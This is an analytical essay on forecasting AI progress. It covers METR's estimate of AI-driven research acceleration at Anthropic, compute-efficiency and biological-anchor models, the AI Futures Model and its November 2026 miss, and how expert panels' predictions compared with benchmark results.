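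The 80% figure helps explain why METR's and Anthropic's answers seem to conflict. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR instead compared the current pace with that of an earlier period. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times its old level. AI would then have multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This is below two and consistent with the speed-up of at least 1.5 times that thezvi reports from the system card for Opus 5.5, released in September.

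The calculation doesn't show whether AI has more than doubled the pace. If the pace tripled and AI still caused 80% of the increase, AI would have multiplied the pace by about 2.1. Anthropic's researchers also had some AI help during the baseline period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure.

Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. Brinsa writes that the private version of the August report put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

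The difference matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Reports of twelvefold productivity

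In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work in October, roughly double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

Even if the answer is accurate, overall progress could speed up by much less. Suppose a researcher spends half the time between having an idea and knowing whether it works on their own work, and the other half waiting for a training run. If AI makes the researcher's own work 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

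In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised a related doubt about a smaller claim. On one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain means AI is as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. Its author thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful.

The amount of code that staff produce is easier to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, argued that it still implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, so the true gain is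 smaller if agents write longer code for the same job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A controlled experiment would be better. The Decoder explains that researchers could compare the same people working with and without AI.

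It is hard to run experiments that require people to work without AI once they depend on it. METR (2026) ran into this problem in a study of software developers that it discussed in February. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and this affected which tasks they chose for the study. If developers leave out the jobs they least want to do by hand, the experiment can miss the work where AI helps most. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which would make the rules easier to enforce.

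### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms which findings depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR worries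 about.

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa objects that outsiders see little of the evidence and see it late, when a model may already be helping to build its successor. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting to get the report at all. He supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence, which would let officials examine it without revealing it to competitors.

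Anthropic's reason for the redactions is strongest for descriptions of research methods. It is weaker for detailed estimates of the acceleration, which METR says it also could not share fully, though even those might show a rival which kind of work is most productive. The redactions also make the 80% figure harder for forecasters to evaluate. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same records might reach a quite different figure.

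McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy. The analysis would be especially useful if it compared successive generations of algorithms trained with equal compute, as Davidson requested.

### When AI improves the next AI

AI assistance creates a new problem for extrapolation because the capabilities that forecasters want to predict also affect future progress. In the earlier equation, everything except compute adds a fixed g points a year. If better models speed up research, g depends on how capable the models already are, and a straight line fitted to past data gives only the current pace of progress.

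Suppose capability is rising by 30 points a year, and each 30-point gain doubles the pace because better models help more with research. The next 30 points then take about nine months, and the 30 after that take half as long. But improvements may also become harder to find. If each 30-point gain also makes further progress twice as hard, the two effects cancel and the pace stays at 30 points a year. If it makes further progress four times as hard, the pace halves with each 30-point gain. Over the next year, capability would rise by about 51 points in the first case, 30 in the second and 23 in the third, although today's pace is the same in all three.

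One year of data since the break is too little to tell these cases apart. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, but a few noisy scores can look like continuing acceleration when the pace has changed only once. METR nevertheless thinks there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, and thezvi reports that the assessment led many people to expect advanced AI sooner.

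AI assistance also weakens one of the main arguments for extrapolating a total, which is that independent sources of progress average out. The same model might help researchers filter pretraining data, write RL tasks and run experiments on new architectures. All three would then speed up together if the model improved, or slow down together if the company had to restrict its use for safety reasons.

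For now, reliance on human researchers limits how much AI progress can speed up further progress. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw some signs that AI will soon do more of the work fully autonomously. If it does, the supply of researchers will limit progress less, and chips or useful data may limit it more.

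METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks.

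## Forecasting models that project each input separately

Some forecasters project each input separately and combine the projections into a forecast of capability, because a trend line fitted to overall progress cannot account for a chip shortage or for AI systems taking over part of the research. This requires them to assume how much each input contributes to progress, which past data leave very uncertain.

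### Multiplying compute by efficiency

The simplest of these models extrapolates effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would need to match a new system. It is calculated by multiplying training compute by an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put growth in training compute at about 4.5-fold a year and use Ho's estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year. Together these give growth by a factor of 13.5, which they report as over tenfold a year. They then multiply by another factor of three for post-training, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic, which brings the total to about 40-fold a year.

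The forecast's reference point is the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was released about four years later. GPT-4 had roughly 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, or closer to ten million times with post-training included. Four more years of growth would multiply effective compute by about 33,000 at 13.5 times a year, or by about 2.7 million at 40 times a year. The forecast is therefore for a somewhat smaller jump than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

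The multiplication works for the past, but it works for the future only if each factor would keep growing at its own rate whatever happened to the other. Suppose the logarithmic growth rate of training compute halves, so that compute grows 2.1 times a year instead of 4.5. The result then depends on how much of the growth in efficiency came from growing compute:

| Case | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Total after three years |
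|---|---|---|---|
| Compute doesn't slow | 3 times | 13.5 times | 2,460 times |
| Compute slows, efficiency is independent of it | 3 times | 6.4 times | 258 times |
| Compute slows, half of efficiency growth depends on it | 2.3 times | 4.8 times | 113 times |
| Compute slows, all efficiency growth depends on it | 1.7 times | 3.7 times | 50 times |

A forecaster who lowers the compute figure but leaves the other figure at 3 assumes the case in the second row. The evidence on scale-dependent improvements suggests that this assumption is too optimistic, but doesn't show by how much.

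Errors in estimates of compute and efficiency are also linked. If an outsider overestimates a new model's training compute by a factor of two, they will underestimate its efficiency by the same factor, and their estimate of effective compute will still be right. The errors no longer cancel this way when a forecaster takes compute growth from one dataset and efficiency growth from another, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do. They cite a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for compute growth in 2022–2024, and note that assumed trends in efficiency may have influenced some of the recent compute estimates.

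### Biological anchors

A forecast of effective compute becomes a forecast of a date once someone says how much is needed. Ajeya Cotra did this in her 2020 report on biological anchors, which Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. She had no direct way to know how much compute it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, so she used several guesses drawn from biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. The rest is division:

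years needed = log(compute required / compute available) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP. If the requirement were 10^35 FLOP (an invented figure), effective compute would have to grow by a factor of a trillion, which would take 11 years at 13.5 times a year and 20 years at 4 times a year. Raising the requirement a hundredfold would add only about two years at the faster rate and three at the slower one. In a model of this form, a modest error in the growth rate can therefore change the forecast more than an enormous error in the requirement, though the biological guesses at the requirement drew most of the attention.

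Cotra's median forecast was in the 2050s. In 2023, Tom Davidson added a term for AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander judges that Cotra's premises held up well but that her date was about twenty years too late.

### When compute slows

Cotra's calculation takes the growth of effective compute as given. Whitfill, whose note on selection bias troubled the estimates of efficiency, has worked with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker on what happens if that growth slows. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treats METR's time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and assumes that spending on compute also drives progress in algorithms. In simplified form,

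ln h = constant + β·(ln C + ln S)

growth rate of S = ρ × growth rate of C

Here h is the time horizon, C is compute, S is algorithmic efficiency, β is the return to effective compute, and ρ is how much efficiency growth comes with each unit of compute growth. The second equation is a standard result in the economics of innovation. If ideas get harder to find while research inputs grow exponentially, efficiency settles into growing at a fixed multiple of the inputs' growth rate. Together the equations give

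growth rate of h = β·(1 + ρ) × growth rate of C

So if compute's growth rate halves, the doubling time of the horizon eventually doubles, as in world C from the earlier example. The further away a milestone is, the longer the delay. Ten doublings take just under six years at seven months each, but almost twelve years at fourteen months each. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker find that a one-month time horizon at 80% success arrives seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued.

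The main evidence for the model is that compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Because of collinearity, this steady growth can't confirm the equation. The model also assumes that AI labour can't keep algorithms improving after compute stops growing. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the model unless compute for experiments grew faster.

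Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model of AI automation, tries to explain the path of compute instead of taking it as an input. People in the simulated economy divide output between consumption and investment, some of which goes to chips and to better hardware and software. This investment raises effective compute, which determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can perform. Automating those tasks raises output, and the higher output pays for more compute.

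The loop lets a forecaster estimate how more expensive chips or more cautious investors would affect output and wages as well as AI. But GATE still needs a figure for the effective compute that full automation requires, which nobody can measure. It also assumes that investors look ahead and invest accordingly. Real investors disagree about whether full automation is coming at all, so a model like this can easily overestimate early investment.

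### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The best-known dispute over a model of this type concerns the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*. One of its methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to calculate when AI systems would reach a horizon chosen as the threshold for a superhuman coder. The calculation also allowed for AI systems speeding up research along the way.

A blogger who writes as titotal objected in 2025 that the result depended heavily on the choice of curve. Many of the simulated futures used a superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, for example 10% less. If the first doubling takes T, all the doublings together take

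T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the current doubling time, however long the horizon is today. If the current doubling time is 4.5 months, this happens in 45 months.

If the target is 12 doublings away, an ordinary exponential reaches it in 54 months and the superexponential in 32. If today's AI systems were a thousand times worse, the target would be ten doublings further away. The ordinary exponential would then take 99 months, but the superexponential would take only 41. Because the superexponential forecast changes so little, it depends mostly on the shape of the curve, and titotal thought that neither the data nor the theory justified that shape.

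Some acceleration is plausible, because a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. A system that was better than people at everything might also have an infinite horizon. These arguments support a curve that bends upwards at some point, but not one that starts bending now or bends by 10% per doubling.

The two sides also disagreed about what a model was good for. titotal recommended looking for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the forecasters never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and argues that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is a fair defence of building a model, as long as readers can see how much of the answer came from the forecasters' judgement.

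### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its earlier forecasting model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The model starts with projections of training compute, compute for experiments, compute for running AI coders, and the number of human researchers. Engineers and AI systems together supply coding labour. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run. How much it learns from them depends on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting the results. The outcome is research effort, R, which adds to an accumulated stock of research, Q. In simplified form,

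growth rate of Q = R / Q

S = Q^r

E = C·S

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is effective compute. The exponent r, the ratio from the debate over a software intelligence explosion, determines how much efficiency grows for each proportional increase in the stock of research. Higher effective compute brings better AI coders and better research taste, which raise R and complete the feedback loop.

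AI help has to keep growing to keep speeding up progress. Suppose it raised R by 70% once and then stayed at that level. Q would at first grow 1.7 times as fast as before, but its growth would soon start to fall back towards the old rate as Q caught up with R. Progress keeps accelerating only if each gain in effective compute raises research effort enough for it to grow faster than the stock.

The group anchors the model to an Automated Coder, an AI for which a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, METR's time horizon determined how much effective compute this would take. The parameters around this milestone differ a lot in how much evidence they have:

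| Quantity | Basis | Change during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | Mostly METR's data | Shortened from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) |
| 80% time horizon of an Automated Coder | Judgement | Kokotajlo lowered it from 3 years to 1 |
| Whether later doublings take less effective compute | Mostly judgement | Still in dispute |
| How much AI speeds up coding now | Estimates of the speed-up at AI companies | Added in August |
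| Speed-up that an Automated Coder would give | Judgement | Added in August |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the changes in the first two rows. The shorter doubling time came from METR's new task suite and from new models that stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This and the other changes moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

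A simple exponential gives a rough idea of how much each change could matter. Going from a horizon of one hour to three working years, at 2,000 hours a year, requires about 12.6 doublings. These take 69 months at 5.5 months each, or 50 months at four months each. Lowering the requirement to one working year then saves another six months. In this calculation, the change in doubling time, which is based on data, has three times the effect of the change in requirement, which is based on an impression. Someone with a different impression could just as easily have added six months.

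By August, the group had become unhappy with the time horizon as an anchor. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two large weaknesses: nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential. This was also one of titotal's main complaints.

The update therefore added two other anchors, revenue and coding uplift, of which the group prefers coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group extrapolates uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means no help. If uplift is 1.5 today and the excess over 1 doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 9 after two years. Uplift is closer than a benchmark to what the group is forecasting. Using it still requires a judgement about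 how much uplift an Automated Coder would give, and a good measurement of current uplift. The forecast timelines became only slightly shorter, and the group said it felt somewhat more confident.

### The miss in November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic contradicted the model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's figures to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. That speed-up also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, whose assumptions about early speed-ups the group had since lowered.

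The group kept the model and filtered its results. The model runs many simulated futures, each with its own values for the uncertain parameters. The group discarded those that didn't match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 and looked at what the rest predicted. Their main milestone was a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations:

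| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming software alone can drive an explosion | During 2027 |
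| Filtered model, 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Filtered model, also 1.2 in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The filtered model gives an earlier date than the extrapolation of research taste because it allows for further automation in the meantime and because the simulations that remain after filtering usually start with better research taste. In the median case, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That estimate looks rather high, since METR rated the best models of that autumn as only borderline at designing evaluations. However, designing evaluations is one kind of research task, and the companies' internal models may be better.

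Adding a second observation, a speed-up of 1.2 in May, led to forecasts of slower progress. The part of the speed-up above 1 would have grown from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling about every 3.3 months. That is very fast, but most of the simulations that reached 1.7 in November had grown even faster. The forecasts changed noticeably with one more data point, which suggests that the first had constrained them only weakly.

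The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic and most extend the same recent acceleration. If that acceleration is temporary, or if METR has overestimated AI's part in it, most of the predicted dates are too early for the same reason.

A strict filter is also flawed because it treats METR's estimate as exact. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. With AI's share fixed at 80%, the AI-driven speed-up could be as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.1 to 2.4, depending on whether the 80% applies to the increase or to its logarithm. The share is also a guess, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) stresses. Suppose the model had given a 4% chance to a speed-up near 1.7 and a 30% chance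 to one near 1.25. Suppose also that the probability of METR reporting what it did was 50% in the first case and 10% in the second. All these numbers except the 4% are invented. Comparing only these two cases, Bayes' rule gives 40% to the first and 60% to the second. If the model was reliable beforehand, a surprising but noisy estimate should shift its forecast only part of the way towards that estimate. If the model was unreliable, there is less reason to trust the simulations that survived the filter.

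Lifland and colleagues consider whether different parameter values or changes to the model's structure could explain the miss. They call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion, but their overall forecasts still changed a lot. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* reports that Lifland's median had been around 2030, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

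To locate the error, Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his view of the second only slightly, because an about twofold speed-up rules out a lack of compute for experiments having already been a severe bottleneck, but not its becoming one later. Since progress did become faster, he argues, anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour has to raise their estimate of the third link instead.

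### Did the model leave out experiment compute?

Tadepalli thinks that people credited AI labour with gains that came partly from chips. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause but did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. He uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

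software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and K is compute for research. If K doubles relative to its trend, software progress becomes 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast. Overall capability progress becomes 1.24 times as fast, because part of it comes from training compute.

A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50% if Anthropic scaled research compute in proportion to the uplift from AI. The exponents are a likely explanation, because if L and K rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the logarithmic gain, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%.

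This is an argument from incentives, since Anthropic has not published its research compute, and a company short of chips may not be able to do what would suit it best. It is also unclear what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was in a sense responsible for both gains. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because a gain that required extra chips will stop when no more chips are available. Davidson's evidence on the second link is also weaker if compute was growing, because progress made under those conditions can't show that labour works without more compute.

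Tadepalli also doubts the size of the uplift. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic would give up 91% of its experiment compute to keep its AI models, because in the equation cutting K to 9% of its level reduces progress about as much as cutting L to a seventh. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In the equation, a 30% cut in compute multiplies progress by 0.7^0.45, or about 0.85, which corresponds to an uplift of only 1.3.

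That is far from the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's Slack polls, but the survey has weaknesses too. It covers a different company and a three-month period, and people may value a loss of chips differently from what the equation implies. Tadepalli himself expects the true effect to be somewhat larger than the survey suggests. A model anchored on uplift needs a current value for it, and two ways of asking researchers give answers that differ by a factor of about nine.

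His other objection concerns the forecast's last step, from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that beats experts at nearly everything. That step may require slow-to-collect data from other fields. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research and has no evidence on this step, so filtering the model to match METR's report can't test what the model assumes about it.

### Inputs that nobody has invented

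All these models improve on methods that already exist. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think that human-level AI needs a new paradigm, and it isn't obvious how to put a growth rate on an invention that hasn't happened. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) tries to estimate the wait from the age of the existing paradigms, using Lindy's law. For a paradigm that is already a years old, the rule gives

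chance of no successor within t years = a / (a + t)

Transformer-based language models are nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. He concludes that even someone who thinks today's methods will fail should take the possibility of human-level AI around 2030 seriously. He regards the rule's estimates as upper limits on the wait because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast.

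The rule can do badly on his own list of landmarks, which has no entries between multi-layer networks in 1967 and the next landmark in 2010. In 1970, the rule would have given a 50% chance of another landmark within three years and only a 7% chance of the forty-year wait that followed. The later gaps on the list are seven, five and two years. The pace may have increased, but people also tend to remember more landmarks from recent years, and nobody knows which of those will still look important in 2050.

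The rule also estimates the wait for an advance of a given size, but the critics are asking about a particular missing ability, which the next advance of that size may not supply.

Alexander argues that new methods need not take years to mature. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the chips are now in place. He expects a successor to continue from wherever language models stop, at about the same rate. That would be true if the new method could use the same chips and data and gained as much from them. But a new method has its own scaling curve, which can't be predicted from the constants of the old one.

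Lindy's law affects a forecast less than the forecaster's belief about whether existing methods are enough. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to the view that existing methods are enough to reach some milestone within three years, and 40% to the view that it needs an advance as large as the language model. Lindy's law adds at most 10 percentage points to the 60%, a quarter of the remaining 40%. If the milestone needs an advance as large as deep learning, it adds about 6. Starting from 30% instead of 60% makes a much bigger difference, and the spacing of past paradigms can't be used to choose between those figures.

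### When separate projections are worth the trouble

In the earlier example with 20 models, the fit measured compute's contribution only to within about 5.4 points a year. This uncertainty doesn't harm the forecast while compute keeps growing as before. If the logarithm of compute starts growing half as fast, a model that projects each input separately has to adjust for the slowdown, and the typical error in that adjustment is half of 5.4 points a year, or about 8 points over three years.

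Ignoring the slowdown causes an error of 18 points in world A and 6 points in world B. The separate model is therefore much better in world A, but in world B a forecaster would usually do slightly better by extending the old line. In world C, where the line is off by 22.5 points, separate projections help only if the forecaster also includes the link between compute and everything else. The case for separate projections is stronger the more the inputs are expected to change, and the more experiments or company data narrow the uncertainty about the split.

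Models that project each input separately also let people disagree more precisely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo stretched the scenario's schedule to fit the slower pace they had measured, and separately adjusted for slower growth in training compute and human labour. A critic can accept the first adjustment and reject the second. Tadepalli could likewise name the input he thought was missing, and publishing Anthropic's compute for experiments over the past two years would do much to show whether he is right.

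Feedback makes the errors harder to control. In a model without it, an overestimate of AI's current uplift changes the forecast by a fixed proportion. In the AI Futures Model, the same overestimate raises projected research effort, which raises effective compute, which raises the uplift again. A forecaster can report a range for every parameter and still be far too confident if the equations leave out a link, because no parameter values will then produce the right forecast. The 4% probability of the speed-up in Kokotajlo's version was conditional on the model's structure being correct.

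## How recent forecasts compare with what happened

Few forecasts of AI progress can be checked yet, because most are about future years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They produced the review for the research organisation RAND and disclose that language models did most of the drafting under human direction. The resolved forecasts come mainly from panels and surveys, and the most recent are mainly about benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026.

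### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

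Participants underestimated AI progress on three language-model benchmarks and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result alone, experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't sceptical of all new technology.

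The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed its members regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The table compares some of their median forecasts with the results. The FrontierMath scores come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review whose author is also on the panel.

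| Measure | When the panel answered | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2025 | For 2030: experts 75%, public 50% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (competitive programming) | November–December 2025 | Experts: 14% for 2026, 33% for 2030 | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | For the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

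On FrontierMath, models passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than three years early. About 23% of experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, and models reached that score in 2026.

Sources report different scores on LiveCodeBench Pro. The panel's question covered only the hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set for the third quarter of 2025, soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on that article, this was 5 of 15 problems. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025 but doesn't identify the problem set. This could be 8 of the same 15 problems, but 53% was also the best score on medium-difficulty problems when the benchmark came out, and no model could solve a hard one then. Only the 33% score can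 safely be compared with the panel's forecast.

With only 15 problems, luck could also have inflated the miss, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would have about a 5% chance of solving five or more. The question also resolves on the best score by any company's model, which favors lucky results.

The time-horizon question covered only eight months. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. If it kept doubling at the rate METR measured since 2019, it would reach 3.7 hours by the end of December. It would reach 5.8 hours at the rate since 2023 and 11 hours at the rate since 2024. The panel's medians were slightly below the lowest of these projections.

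The experts' longer-range forecast implied even slower growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours four years later means doubling about every three years, compared with every six and a half months in the slowest of METR's trends. Together, the experts' medians imply that growth was about to fall well below the trend, though medians from separate questions may not match any one person's view.

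### Forecasters who did better

Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
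|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Their FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right. Some forecasters benefited from the announcement of OpenAI's o3 around the time of the survey, which raised the best score to 24%. Belief in fast progress doesn't seem to explain the group's accuracy, since members who expected such machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner. Epoch thinks the group was wrong about Cybench partly because some members judged the benchmark hard without extrapolating its scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing results that would make their models look dangerous.

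The same group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold a year. Extrapolating at those rates would have given at most $19.2 billion, even from an updated starting figure of $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold from that figure.

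### Unconfirmed results in mathematics

The largest forecasting errors may turn out to be in mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers about future milestones. As Todd reports it, their median date for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

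Experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) answered an easier question, whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one. They gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Todd thinks the solution is probably correct, but nobody has formally validated it, and that could take several years. If it holds, the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late, but the forecast shouldn't count as resolved until the solution is validated. OpenAI also claims to have solved hundreds of other open problems.

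The results of surveys of this kind also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Economic deployment takes time, but 69 years is a very long delay if machines can already do every task better than people.

### A forecast between two trends

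Todd scores his own forecasts as well as other people's. In March 2025 he argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agent scaffolding would all continue to drive progress through 2028, and so far all four have. But he also projected how capable AI would be by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, and by his own count three or four of those numbers were too low and about three were on track.

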